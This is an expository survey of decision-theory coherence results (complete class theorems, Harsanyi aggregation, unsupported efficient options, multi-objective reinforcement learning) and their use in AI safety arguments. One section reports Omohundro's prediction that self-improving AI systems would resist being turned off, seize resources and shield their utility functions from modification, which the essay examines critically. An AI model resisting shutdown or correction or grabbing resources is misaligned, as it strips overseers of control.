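Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, sets out the assumptions for the case of finitely many states. With randomized rules allowed:

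- Every undominated rule has the lowest expected loss for some prior. This needs no further condition on the option set.
- If the option set has a lower boundary and includes it, every rule that doesn't have the lowest expected loss for any prior is dominated by one that does. Statisticians call the rules in this second group a complete class, because nobody needs to look outside it.

The lower boundary consists of the lists of losses that no possible rule, or limit of possible rules, improves on. The condition in the second statement excludes cases where improvement never ends. If the gardener could bring the loss as close to $1 as they liked but never down to $1, then whichever rule they picked, some other rule would dominate it.

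The converse of the first statement is that a rule with the lowest expected loss is undominated. This holds if the prior gives every state a positive probability, but it can fail if some state has probability zero. Suppose a neighbor offers to pay for half of any frost damage, free of charge. For a gardener who gives frost zero probability, never covering the plants and declining the offer has the lowest expected loss, but it is dominated by never covering them and accepting.

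We can't simply ban such priors, though. Suppose a forecaster states a probability a of rain and loses (1 − a)² if it rains and a² if it doesn't. The forecaster minimizes expected loss by stating the probability they hold. Stating zero is undominated, because any other forecast has a larger loss if it doesn't rain, but it is best only for a forecaster whose prior probability of rain is zero. This forecast is the statistical counterpart of the point (1,0) on the disc.

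Popular statements of the theorem disagree about this. In *Complete Class* (2018), AI safety researcher Abram Demski says that a rule is undominated if and only if it is best for some prior, but the gardener who declines the neighbor's offer is a counterexample. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley requires the prior to give every state a positive probability. This requirement is correct when there are finitely many states, observations and actions, because the option set then has flat sides, but it leaves out the forecaster. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, covered finitely many distributions and decisions. Li and Meeden (1994), in *A Minimal Complete Class Theorem for Decision Problems*, used a stepwise method for finitely many states. Each prior in their sequence chooses among the rules that tie for best under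 the earlier priors, much as Che and colleagues use one set of weights after another.

Demski also gives an example of how much the theorem depends on randomizing. An agent has three actions, worth (2,2), (1,10) and (10,1) in two possible worlds. None of them dominates another, yet no prior makes the first one best. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the other two, it gets an average of 5.5 in each world, so the first action is dominated. But an agent that tosses the coin ends up with either 1 or 10. It's better off only if the numbers already measure value in a way that makes their average what matters to the agent.

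### What goes in and what comes out

Wald's theorem takes as given how bad each action is in each state, on a scale that makes averaging legitimate. It derives probabilities, but not the utility function. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) objects that the theorem begins by assuming that agents have a utility function and that bigger values are always better. Thornley makes the related objection that the theorem presupposes complete preferences.

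Demski knows that this is a lot to assume, and sketches a way to assume less. He doesn't need to assume the forecast's error rates, because we can count "frost after a mild forecast" as a state of its own. He doesn't need to assume numerical losses either if the agent ranks lotteries within each state and the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, since we can then derive numbers from it. He then tries to weaken those axioms. He argues that if each possible result of a coin toss is also a separate state, any violation of independence leaves the agent with a dominated plan. Without continuity, some utilities may be infinitely large compared with others. Even with these changes, the theorem still assumes that the agent has a ranking in each state.

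The theorem has the advantage of not needing a trader. Demski objects to money pumps and Dutch books because they condemn an agent for how it would respond to deals that nobody may ever offer. Here, the critic shows the agent a better rule for the decision it actually faces. Refusing every trade protects an agent from money pumps, but not from this kind of criticism.

To restate the gardener's table in terms of resources instead of losses, we have to list the plants separately from spending. The table is already in dollars, but the $10 it includes for the plants is a judgment about their worth, not money the gardener spends. If we counted only spending, never covering would dominate every other rule. With the plants listed separately, each rule has three entries: average spending if there is a frost, average spending if there isn't, and the chance that the plants survive a frost. For following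 the forecast, these are $1.60, $0.40 and 80%.

The hyperplane argument now gives a weight to each entry, including one for saving the plants. Wald's version needed the value of the plants as an input, but here we can roughly infer it from the gardener's behavior. If the gardener gives frost a 20% chance and a dollar matters equally in both states, following the forecast implies that the plants are worth between $4 and $34. With a 50% chance of frost, the same behavior implies a value between $2.50 and $10. The weight on saving the plants is the chance of frost multiplied by their value, so somebody who sees only the choice can't separate the chance from the value.

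When costs are measured in a resource, anyone with the receipts can check which rule spends less. But comparing average spending assumes that the gardener doesn't mind risk, so that a sure cost of $2 is as good as a coin flip between nothing and $4. The weights on spending are also no longer pure probabilities, as with the farmer's drought ticket.

### People in place of states

Demski points out that the same geometry applies when the entries in each list correspond to people instead of states of the world. An option is then a list of utilities, one per person. Dominance means that somebody gains and nobody loses, and the supporting weights measure how much each person counts in the decision.

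The economist John Harsanyi proved a stronger result of this kind in 1955. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, states it for a group that has a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, as does each of its members, over a convex set of options, usually lotteries. If the group likes x at least as much as y whenever every member does, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with nonnegative weights, plus a constant.

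In outline, the proof starts from the assumption that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The group's utility therefore depends only on its members' utilities. This dependence must be linear because, for the members and the group alike, the utility of a coin flip is the average of the utilities of its prizes. We can choose nonnegative weights on the members' utilities because the group can't rank one option below another if every member likes the first at least as much as the second.

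Harsanyi's conclusion goes beyond what a single efficient choice can establish, since the same weights apply to every choice the group makes. But he gets this by assuming that the group already maximizes expected utility. The theorem shows what such a group maximizes if it respects unanimous preferences, not that respecting them would make an inconsistent group a maximizer.

That assumption also has an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose a household is indifferent between an option that gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, and one that gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. It must then be indifferent between either option and a coin flip between them, which gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. A sure option worth 0.5 to both is as good for each of them as the flip, so the household must also be indifferent between that option and the one that gives Ann 1 and Ben 0. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey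 (2024) argue in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that Harsanyi's representation, which they say underlies most applied work on economic welfare, may overlook important questions of distribution. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights or require them to be equal.

Real groups, like real agents, are rarely perfectly efficient, but the result still holds approximately when a group wastes a little, as long as the group has an expected utility function of its own. Nascimento supposes that if everybody likes x at least as much as y, the group's utility for x may still be lower than its utility for y, but by at most ε. He proves that some weighted sum of the members' utilities is then within ε/2 of the group's utility for every option. For example, if the group's utilities run from 0 to 100 and it never overrides its members by more than 2 points, a weighted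 sum matches the group's utilities to within 1 point.

### Principals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result becomes more complicated when people have different beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two principals, people or organizations that a machine acts for. They might be two nations that share a powerful AI system or a couple that buys a household robot. The principals agree on a policy, which specifies what the machine does after every possible series of observations. Each principal judges the policy by their own utility function and beliefs.

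The machine can pick a policy at random at the start and stick to it, so the possible pairs of expected utilities form a convex set, and the hyperplane argument applies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximizes a weighted sum of the two expected utilities, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. (The equivalence is this tidy because Critch counts a policy as optimal unless another one is strictly better for both principals. Under the stricter definition, a zero weight could let in wasteful policies.)

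He then works out that, as evidence arrives, the policy must multiply each principal's initial weight by the probability that principal had given to what the machine has since observed. The principal who predicted better therefore gains influence over the machine's goals as well as its predictions.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half, and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and 10% sure that it will look green, while Bob believes the reverse. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

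Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 0.5. After the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the weighted sum is 27 if Alice gets the whole cake and 20 if they split it. With equal weights, the sums would have been 15 and 20, and the robot would have split the cake. No fixed weights produce the bet. The robot always gives Bob the cake if Alice has less than a third of the weight, always gives it to Alice if she has more than two thirds, and always splits it in between. However the robot breaks ties at the two borderline values, at least one of the two people expects less than 27.

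The weights change by the same formula as Bayesian updating. The robot acts like a single agent that is unsure whether Alice's beliefs describe the world and her wishes matter, or Bob's beliefs describe the world and his wishes matter, although nobody in the story believes either of those things. When the principals share the same beliefs, observations change both weights by the same factor, so the robot maximizes a fixed weighted sum like Harsanyi's. Demski compares the general case to futarchy, economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people vote on values and bet on facts, except that here the principals bet their votes.

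The robot's whole policy maximizes the sum with equal weights on Alice and Bob. Someone who watched only what the robot did after it saw red would infer that Alice counted for more than twice as much as Bob. So an observer who doesn't know where in the plan they started watching can get the weights wrong, even when the agent wastes nothing.

Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He acknowledges that in practice they might learn from each other or misreport what they believe. The bet looks good to both only because they disagree. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average from the bet, compared with 20 from splitting the cake. Anyone who thinks the chance of red is between one third and two thirds expects both to do worse with the bet than with the split, so whether the robot's policy is wasteful depends on whose probabilities we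 use.

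## Efficient choices that no weights support, 1960s onward

Suppose an agent must choose one of three options, containing (0,10), (4,4) and (10,0) units of two goods. The middle option is efficient, because each of the others has less of one good. But no weights on the two goods give it the highest weighted sum. If the weights add up to 1, its sum is always 4. One of the goods must have a weight of at least 1/2, so the option with 10 units of that good has a sum of at least 5.

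The hyperplane argument doesn't apply here because the option set isn't convex. An agent that takes (4,4) over (10,0) gives up 6 units of the first good to get 4 of the second, so a unit of the second good must be worth at least 1.5 units of the first. Turning down (0,10) implies that a unit of the first good is worth at least 1.5 units of the second. The workshop manager's settings also implied contradictory rates, but the manager could have had more of both parts, while this agent has wasted nothing.

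In optimization, an efficient option is supported if it has the highest weighted sum under some weights, and unsupported otherwise. *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023) explains that unsupported options lie inside the convex hull, the set of all mixtures of the available options. They are common when options come in whole units. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) notes that they may be the majority of efficient solutions there, and *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that their number may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

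Budgeting is also harder when projects must be funded whole. Suppose a health agency has $10 million. Project A costs $6 million and saves 12 lives, while B and C each cost $5 million and save 9. The agency can't afford A together with either of the others, so it saves the most lives, 18, by funding B and C, even though A saves the most lives per dollar.

If the agency put a price on a life and funded every project worth more than its cost, it would need a price of at least $556,000 to fund B and C. At that price, A's 12 lives are worth about $6.7 million, so the agency should fund A as well. A price above $667,000 explains why the agency prefers B and C together to A alone with $4 million left over. But no price explains each funding decision separately, a complication that Yudkowsky's essay mentions for large options. The rule that an efficient plan applies the same weights to each choice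 assumes that one choice doesn't affect what is available for the next, but these projects compete for one budget.

Researchers call this a knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. *The multiobjective multidimensional knapsack problem* (2010) traces unsupported solutions in such problems to the lack of convexity. In our example, funding only B is efficient but unsupported, because it is better than funding nothing only if a life is worth at least $556,000, and better than funding A only if a life is worth at most $333,000.

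Unsupported options differ from (1,0) on the quarter disc, where the agent turns down better and better rates as the trades get smaller. To exclude cases like (1,0), Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, called an efficient option properly efficient if there is a finite number M such that any switch that gains some of one good loses at least 1/M times as much of some other good. He proved that an option with the highest weighted sum under all-positive weights is always properly efficient. The converse needs convexity. For example, the unsupported option (4,4) is properly efficient with M = 1.5, since either switch gains 6 units of one good and loses 4 of the other. Every efficient option on a finite menu is properly efficient, because there are only finitely many switches to check.

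### Maximizing without constant exchange rates

The agent that takes (4,4) can still be a maximizer. For example, it might value each option at the smaller of its two amounts, which makes the three options worth 0, 4 and 0. If these values are in dollars, the agent will pay up to $4 to switch from (10,0) to (4,4) and will demand $4 to switch back. It has no losing cycles and no bid-ask gap, and the values are a potential function. It just has no constant exchange rate between the two goods. (By this rule, extra units of only one good are worthless, so the agent might throw them away. Adding a tiny fraction of the sum of the two amounts fixes this.)

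A similar function, the Tchebycheff function, can make any efficient option the best one, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) report in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. It uses an ideal point slightly better than anything available in every good, and measures how far each option falls short of that point in each good. It multiplies each shortfall by a weight and scores the option by its largest weighted shortfall, so a smaller score is better. If each good's weight is inversely proportional to the chosen option's shortfall in it, that option's weighted shortfalls are all equal. Any option that scored as well would need at least as much of every good, so it would either be identical to the chosen one or dominate it.

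So one efficient choice can't show that an agent isn't a maximizer. We have to compare its choices from different menus. Suppose an agent takes (4,4) from the original three options but (10,0) when only (4,4) and (10,0) are available. Each choice is efficient, but no utility function makes both strictly best. A trader can offer the agent a swap from (10,0) to either of the other options, and later offer only the swap back. If the agent will pay a cent for each swap, it ends up with (10,0) again and is 2 cents poorer.

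An observer running this test also has to know what the agent already has. Roijers and colleagues describe an agent that wants the smaller of its two totals to be as large as possible, and can add either (4,4) or (0,5) to what it has. If it starts with (3,3), it should take (4,4), because (7,7) has a larger minimum than (3,8). If it starts with (5,0), it should take (0,5), because (5,5) has a larger minimum than (9,4). Someone who saw these choices but not the starting totals would think the agent had changed its mind. If the agent traded one total against the other at a constant rate, its earlier gains would not affect its choice.

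### Filling in the dent

If only averages matter, choosing by coin toss can restore convexity, as in Demski's example with three actions. A fair toss between (10,0) and (0,10) gives (5,5) on average, which beats (4,4). Equal weights support this toss, but they support every other mixture of the two extremes just as well, so they don't explain why an agent would prefer a fair coin to a biased one.

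*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) makes that condition more exact by distinguishing the utility of the average result from the average utility of the actual results. If utility is the smaller of the two amounts, the coin toss scores 5 by the first standard and 0 by the second, because the agent always ends up with none of one good. An agent that maximizes average utility is an expected utility maximizer and rightly keeps (4,4). An agent that maximizes the utility of the average result prefers the toss to either of its prizes, although it considers each prize worthless. This preference violates independence, so the agent isn't an expected utility maximizer, even though weights support its choice.

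Roijers and colleagues suggest that the second standard may be more appropriate when an agent carries out its policy only once. They also point out that tossing a coin may be improper whatever the averages are, for example when a doctor chooses a patient's treatment.

Repetition can have the same effect without any randomness. If the agent faces the three options twice and can add up the results, taking each extreme once gives it (10,10), while taking (4,4) twice gives it only (8,8). So a choice that was efficient on its own becomes part of a wasteful plan. Some efficient totals still have no weights that support them, such as (14,4), which comes from taking (10,0) once and (4,4) once. However many rounds there are, an efficient plan takes (4,4) at most once, because replacing two of them with one of each extreme gains 2 units of each good.

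Repetition helps only if the agent can wait. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from D. J. White in which the options are (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1). Alternating between the first two beats always taking the third if each round counts for more than half as much as the one before. With our options, always taking (4,4) is undominated if each round counts for less than 40% as much as the one before, because an agent that first takes 10 of one good gets the other too late to make up for the delay. Repetition also doesn't help if the agent can't carry goods over from one round to the next, since plenty of food today and plenty of water tomorrow is a poor substitute for some of each on both days.

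The choices don't have to be identical. In the 1960s Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman showed that the sum of many option sets is nearly convex, even if none of the sets is. Starr (1969), in *Quasi-Equilibria in Markets with Non-Convex Preferences*, used this kind of result to study an economy in which people trade goods they already have. He showed that non-convex preferences cause only a limited departure from equilibrium, and that the limit doesn't depend on the number of traders. A large enough economy has arrangements as close to equilibrium as we like. A market can therefore have prices that nearly work for everybody even if traders' preferences aren't all convex.

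Suppose there are N goods and each option set fits inside a ball of radius L. By the Shapley-Folkman theorem, as Starr (2010) states it, every point in the convex hull of the sets' sum is then within L√N of a total the agent can reach. The bound doesn't depend on the number of sets. Our three options fit inside a circle of radius 5√2, so with two goods the bound is 5√2 × √2 = 10. Over 100 rounds, the agent can therefore get within 10 units of the total for any mixture of the options, or within 0.1 units per round. Fradelizi, Madiman and colleagues credit the 1969 result that per-round averages approach the convex hull to Shapley, Folkman and Starr and, independently, to Emerson and Greenleaf.

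The health agency benefits from scale too. If it could fund parts of projects, it would pay for all of A and four fifths of B, and save 19.2 lives on average instead of 18. A price of about $556,000 per life would fit this plan, since A costs less than that per life saved and the other two cost exactly that. If the projects are indivisible but the agency has $100 million and ten projects of each type, it can spend the whole budget on all ten A projects and eight of the others, saving 192 lives. This is as many as it could save with divisible projects, and the same price fits.

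But the bound is useful only if L√N is small compared with the total. One very large choice can make L large, even among many small ones. If every choice affects different people, and we count each person's benefit as a separate good, then N also grows with the number of choices. Giving 10 units to Ann today and 10 to a stranger tomorrow doesn't compensate Ben. The agent must also coordinate its choices. If it treats each menu as the only one it will see, it can take (4,4) a hundred times and end up with 400 of each good instead of 500.

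### Weighted sums in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for the results of its actions. When there are several kinds of reward, researchers often give each one a weight and train the agent on the weighted sum. To get a choice of trade-offs, they repeat the training with different weights.

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explained geometrically why this approach reaches every part of the efficient set only when the set has a convex shape. They also explained why evenly spaced weights usually don't produce evenly spaced results, even with a convex shape. The best result depends on how the weights compare with the slope of the efficient curve. For example, the workshop could try weights on axles of 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, with the rest of the weight on bolts. The first three settings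 lead to 4 bolts, the next five to 3 of each part, and the last three to 4 axles. The eleven settings produce only three different outputs and miss every efficient output between the corners.

Roijers and colleagues define a convex coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best policy for every choice of positive weights. In their example, a mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less mineral overall. The set might include only the first two options, yet the owner may prefer the third to satisfy clients with different interests.

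If the owner judges policies by their average results and accepts random ones, the convex coverage set is still enough. Choosing randomly among its members, with the right probabilities, can produce every efficient combination of averages, so some mixture is best for any preference that favors more of each reward. Roijers and colleagues conclude that an algorithm needs to find unsupported policies only if the owner might not have constant exchange rates between rewards and won't accept randomness.

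Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested algorithms in that situation using a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which an agent steers a submarine toward treasures. More distant treasures are worth more, but every step carries a penalty. The 10 efficient results form a dent. With 11 evenly spaced pairs of weights, an algorithm that used weighted sums found only the 2 extremes. The same algorithm with a Tchebycheff function found 3. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps track of undominated combinations instead of reducing them to one number, found 9.

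In theory, the Tchebycheff function could have picked out all 10. An example from Roijers and colleagues suggests one reason that learning with it is hard. Suppose the ideal point is (3,3), both weights are a half, and the agent receives (0,3) in one step and (3,0) in the next. The total matches the ideal and scores 0. But if we score the steps separately, each gets about −1.5, for a total of about −3. Standard learning methods rely on adding up scores from separate steps, which works for weighted sums but not for the Tchebycheff function. In Shah and Jeewa's second test, with three kinds of reward, the weighted sums found more solutions than the Tchebycheff function did.

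Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, handle this by applying a smoothed Tchebycheff function to average total rewards. They study problems with finitely many states and actions, where random policies make the set of possible averages convex. They prove that each choice of positive weights then leads to exactly one efficient combination of averages, and that every efficient combination is best for some weights. As long as no weight gets too close to zero, a small change in the weights changes the result only slightly.

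Suppose the agent can mix our two extremes, (10,0) and (0,10), in any proportion. As the weight on the first good rises past a half, the mixture with the highest weighted sum jumps from (0,10) to (10,0). Under the ordinary Tchebycheff function with an ideal point of (10,10), the best mixture instead shifts gradually. It gives 6 and 4 when the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and 7 and 3 when they are 0.7 and 0.3. Kubo and colleagues built their smoothed version into a neural network that takes the weights as an input. Across eight test tasks, it had the best average rank among recent methods when they were ranked by how much of the space of results their solutions dominated.

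Dents are still a problem without that convexity. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource allocation tests, found the smoothed function more robust than weighted sums but still limited when the efficient set has both dents and gaps. The method in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outperformed earlier ones on its benchmarks, but it uses weighted sums, so it can recover only the extremes in Deep Sea Treasure. An agent trained this way may well behave as if it had constant exchange rates, but that would be because its designers built them into the training. Avoiding waste doesn't require such rates, since an agent can go for any of the 10 treasures without wasting anything.

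## The argument enters AI safety, 2007 to 2017

In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that AI systems able to rewrite their own software would give themselves consistent exchange rates, regardless of how their designers first built them, because inconsistent preferences waste resources.

In a March 2008 talk that he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro calls a system exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit, as judged by its own values. This can happen without a trader, since someone with circular preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago could use up time and energy just by driving from one to the next.

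Omohundro thinks competition already removes some of these weaknesses. Traders look for irrational behavior they can make money from, and a species can evolve to take advantage of another's mistakes. But competition affects only the weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting. A system that can inspect its own code could look for all its weaknesses, and would have a reason to fix each one unless the fix would take too many resources. He argues that such a system would end up maximizing expected utility.

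He concludes from this that even a robot built to play chess would try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play while it's off, and would try to steal resources. The abstract of his 2008 paper, posted as *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), adds that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification.

All of this depends on a theorem that only expected utility maximizers are free of these weaknesses, which Omohundro calls vulnerabilities. *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) credits the theorem to von Neumann and to Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, who extended his work to subjective probabilities. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention waste, so Omohundro tried to make the connection himself in an appendix to his 2007 paper.

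The mathematician Warren D. Smith went through the appendix in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (Smith, 2008). It begins with circular preferences and then turns to lotteries. Suppose an agent values one prize at $10 and another at nothing, but values a coin flip between them at $6 instead of $5. A bookie sells the agent the flip for $6, tosses the coin, and buys back whichever prize the agent won at the agent's valuation. The bookie loses $4 if it was the $10 prize and gains $6 if it wasn't, an average gain of $1 per round. After 100 rounds, the bookie has about a 97% chance of being ahead.

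This loss differs slightly from the one Omohundro defined. The agent may come out ahead in any one round, and a long series makes a loss very likely but not certain. People who insure their houses also lose money on average, but most would say they get something in return. Smith adds that the argument assumes money and a willingness to pay for better states of the world, and suspects that it is weaker without them.

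### Axioms the appendix skips

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley objects that Omohundro ignores completeness, and so treats any agent without circular preferences as if it had a full ranking. For example, a pizza buyer might prefer onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, but refuse to swap onion and mushroom in either direction. No series of swaps this buyer would accept leads back to the original pizza, yet the buyer's preferences aren't transitive.

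Preferences can be transitive but incomplete. Thornley imagines somebody who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If the egg and the album had the same utility, this person would prefer the egg with the dollar.

Omohundro also leaves out continuity. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, found no argument that an agent must lose resources if it violates this axiom, only a weaker argument. Suppose an agent refuses to run any risk, however small, of a particular disaster. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller one. That may be foolish, but the agent gets a little safety for its penny, so it hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss.

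On independence, Thornley notes that Omohundro presents his reasoning about lotteries as a simpler version of a 1987 paper by the economist Jerry Green. Green assumed all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms and claimed to give independence "only a qualified bolstering." Bales suspects that an argument from exploitation can support completeness after all, at least when the aim is to predict what an AI will do. Even then, continuity would be missing, so the appendix wouldn't establish expected utility.

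### One price for a life

Omohundro was on firmer ground about how an efficient system divides up a resource. In the Stanford talk, he considers two programs that share a fixed amount of memory and run faster when they have more of it. If an extra megabyte would save one program 5 seconds and the other 2, moving a megabyte to the first saves about 3 seconds overall. At the best split, a little more memory speeds up both programs at the same rate. He applies the same reasoning to the sizes of an animal's heart and lungs. (Equal rates don't guarantee the best split unless each extra bit of memory helps less than the last, which he thinks is typical.)

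Yudkowsky used a similar idea to argue for consistent prices in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, written for the website Arbital in 2017 and posted on the forum LessWrong in 2019. His main example is Robert, a hospital administrator from a psychology experiment published in 2000. Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other things the hospital needs. Most of the subjects got angry at him for even considering the question.

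Yudkowsky gives Robert a $100 million budget and a long list of options. The transplant would save 1 life, a $100,000 dialysis machine would save 3, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses would save 100. Robert wants to save as many lives as possible and doesn't care about money.

Yet if he succeeds, he will act as if he had put a dollar price on a life. Suppose he pays for the transplant and turns down the dialysis machine. By doing the opposite, he could save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. Once no such swap can help, there is a cutoff, such as $500,000 per life, and he accepts the options below it and rejects those above it. Money matters to his decisions only because spending on one patient leaves less for others.

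Robert doesn't need to have a cutoff in mind, and his choices don't need to determine an exact one. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000, and has no options in between, then cutoffs of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

Yudkowsky points out that large options complicate this. Robert can't spend $200 million to save 100,000 lives, even though that is only $2,000 per life. And if he has $4 million left, he may have to pass up saving 15 lives for $5 million and instead save 8 for $4 million, at a worse rate. Yudkowsky replies that Robert is still buying the best options he can afford, as someone with a consistent price would. But that doesn't always save the most lives, as the health agency with three indivisible projects found.

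### Several kinds of patient

Suppose Robert thinks that one 10-year-old matters as much as five 70-year-olds. He might move $100,000 from a program that saves 8 old people to one that saves 2 children. That saves 6 fewer people, so he is no longer trying to save as many lives as possible. We can still hold his spending to the weaker standard of Pareto efficiency, with each age group counted as a separate good.

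Yudkowsky argues that this is enough to force consistent rates between age groups. He imagines that Robert also gives up 1 child elsewhere to save 2 old people. The first decision makes sense only if a child is worth at least 4 old people, and the second only if a child is worth at most 2.

Yet if Robert makes each decision once, he saves 1 more child and 6 fewer old people than if he had made neither, which isn't a pure loss. This is wasteful only if he could have split the first decision, moving half the money and leaving the other program alone. He would then have saved the same extra child and only 4 fewer old people. If he couldn't split it, any other combination that saved more of one group would have saved fewer of the other.

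Yudkowsky doesn't pursue this example, and switches to fruit "to reduce distraction." Alice makes three trades:

| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 |
| After giving 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| After giving 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| After giving 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice has lost 3 apples and gained nothing, so she would have done better to refuse every trade. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3, and no single price is consistent with all of these trades. Yudkowsky claims that, for any number of kinds of fruit, if no set of relative values fits Alice's trades, she could have rearranged them to end up with more of at least one fruit and no less of any other.

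### The theorem behind the claim

The mathematics here is a theorem of the alternative, meaning a theorem that exactly one of two statements is true. For any finite list of trades that an agent accepts, either

- some prices, all of them positive, make every trade at least fair, so that what the agent gets is worth at least what it gives up; or
- some non-negative multiples of the trades add up to a pure loss, which leaves the agent with less of at least one good and more of none.

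We can write each trade as a pair of changes, first in apples and then in oranges. Alice's trades are (−8, 2), (2, −1) and (3, −1), which add up to (−3, 0), so she lost 3 apples and gained nothing. If she had given only 4 apples for the first 2 oranges, every trade would have been at least fair at a price of 2 apples per orange, and she would have finished with 9 apples and 1 orange.

The two statements can't both be true. If every trade is worth at least zero at the same set of positive prices, then any sum of non-negative multiples of those trades is also worth at least zero at those prices, but a pure loss is worth less than zero.

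We can see why one of them must be true by plotting each trade as an arrow from the origin, with the change in apples on the horizontal axis and the change in oranges on the vertical axis. The sums of non-negative multiples of these arrows form a convex region, usually a wedge. Pure losses fill the quadrant below and to the left of the origin. If the region contains no pure loss, a straight line through the origin separates it from that quadrant, as in the hyperplane argument. The region includes its edges because there are finitely many trades, so we can choose a line that touches the quadrant only at the origin. The slope of that line gives a positive exchange rate.

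The theorem also covers trades that Alice refuses, if we list them in reverse. A refusal makes sense only if what she would have given up is worth at least as much as what she would have gotten. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice will trade 4 strawberries for a plum but won't trade 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple. Values of 2 apples for an orange, half an apple for a plum and a tenth of an apple for a strawberry fit both decisions. When no values fit, the multiples show which trades she should have skipped and which refused trades she should have made.

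### Trades that can't be split

But the agent may not be able to make a fraction of a trade. Suppose an agent values its fruit at the number of apples times the number of oranges. It starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, which it values at 8, and trades 3 apples for another orange. It now has 5 apples and 2 oranges, which it values at 10. Then it sells a tenth of an orange for 0.28 apples, leaving it with 5.28 apples and 1.9 oranges, which it values at 10.032.

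Both trades were improvements, but the agent bought at 3 apples per orange and sold at 2.8, so no constant price fits both. By the theorem, some multiples of the trades must add up to a pure loss. Together, a tenth of the purchase and the whole sale lose the agent 0.02 apples and leave its oranges unchanged. The agent would have done better to make nine tenths of the purchase and skip the sale, which would have left it with 5.3 apples and 1.9 oranges.

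If the purchase was all or nothing, though, the agent had only four possible results:

| Trades made | Apples | Oranges | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Purchase only | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Sale only | 8.28 | 0.9 | 7.452 |
| Both | 5.28 | 1.9 | 10.032 |

The agent chose the result with the highest value, and none of the other results dominates it. So the agent wasted nothing available to it and maximized a utility function, but its trades don't fit any constant price.

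If it could have split the purchase, it would have bought only five sixths of an orange and stopped at 5.5 apples and about 1.83 oranges. At that point the agent values a small piece of orange at exactly 3 apples per orange, so it would have turned down the offer of 2.8. Its trades would then have fit a single price, the seller's. Another agent with different tastes might have bought a different amount at the same price. A consistent price can therefore come from the offers available as much as from what the agent wants.

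Yudkowsky turns consistent prices into a utility function by picking a unit. If an apple counts as 1, an orange as 2 and a plum as 0.5, we can add up the value of any basket. Adding values this way makes the hundredth orange worth as much as the first, which utility functions in general don't require.

The theorem also doesn't account for what the agent knew at the time. If Alice traded 4 apples per orange because she expected a shortage, then sold at 2 and 3 when it never came, her preferences may have been consistent throughout, and she lost 3 apples because her forecast was wrong.

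### From prices to probabilities

Yudkowsky says in a note to the essay that nothing in it is a real proof, and describes its examples as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist." Alice's trades show one way that inconsistent rates can cause a loss. The theorem of the alternative shows that his general claim about fruit is true when the agent can make any fraction of the trades on offer. His broadest claim is that any agent doing as well as possible at anything must act on consistent relative values. If that means constant exchange rates, the agent with the indivisible purchase is a counterexample.

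To introduce chance, Yudkowsky offers somebody a coin flip in exchange for an apple. Heads wins an orange and tails wins 3 plums. At his prices the prizes are worth 2 apples and 1.5 apples, so refusing is a mistake whatever the chance of heads. (The refusal costs actual apples only if the person can sell the prizes at those prices.)

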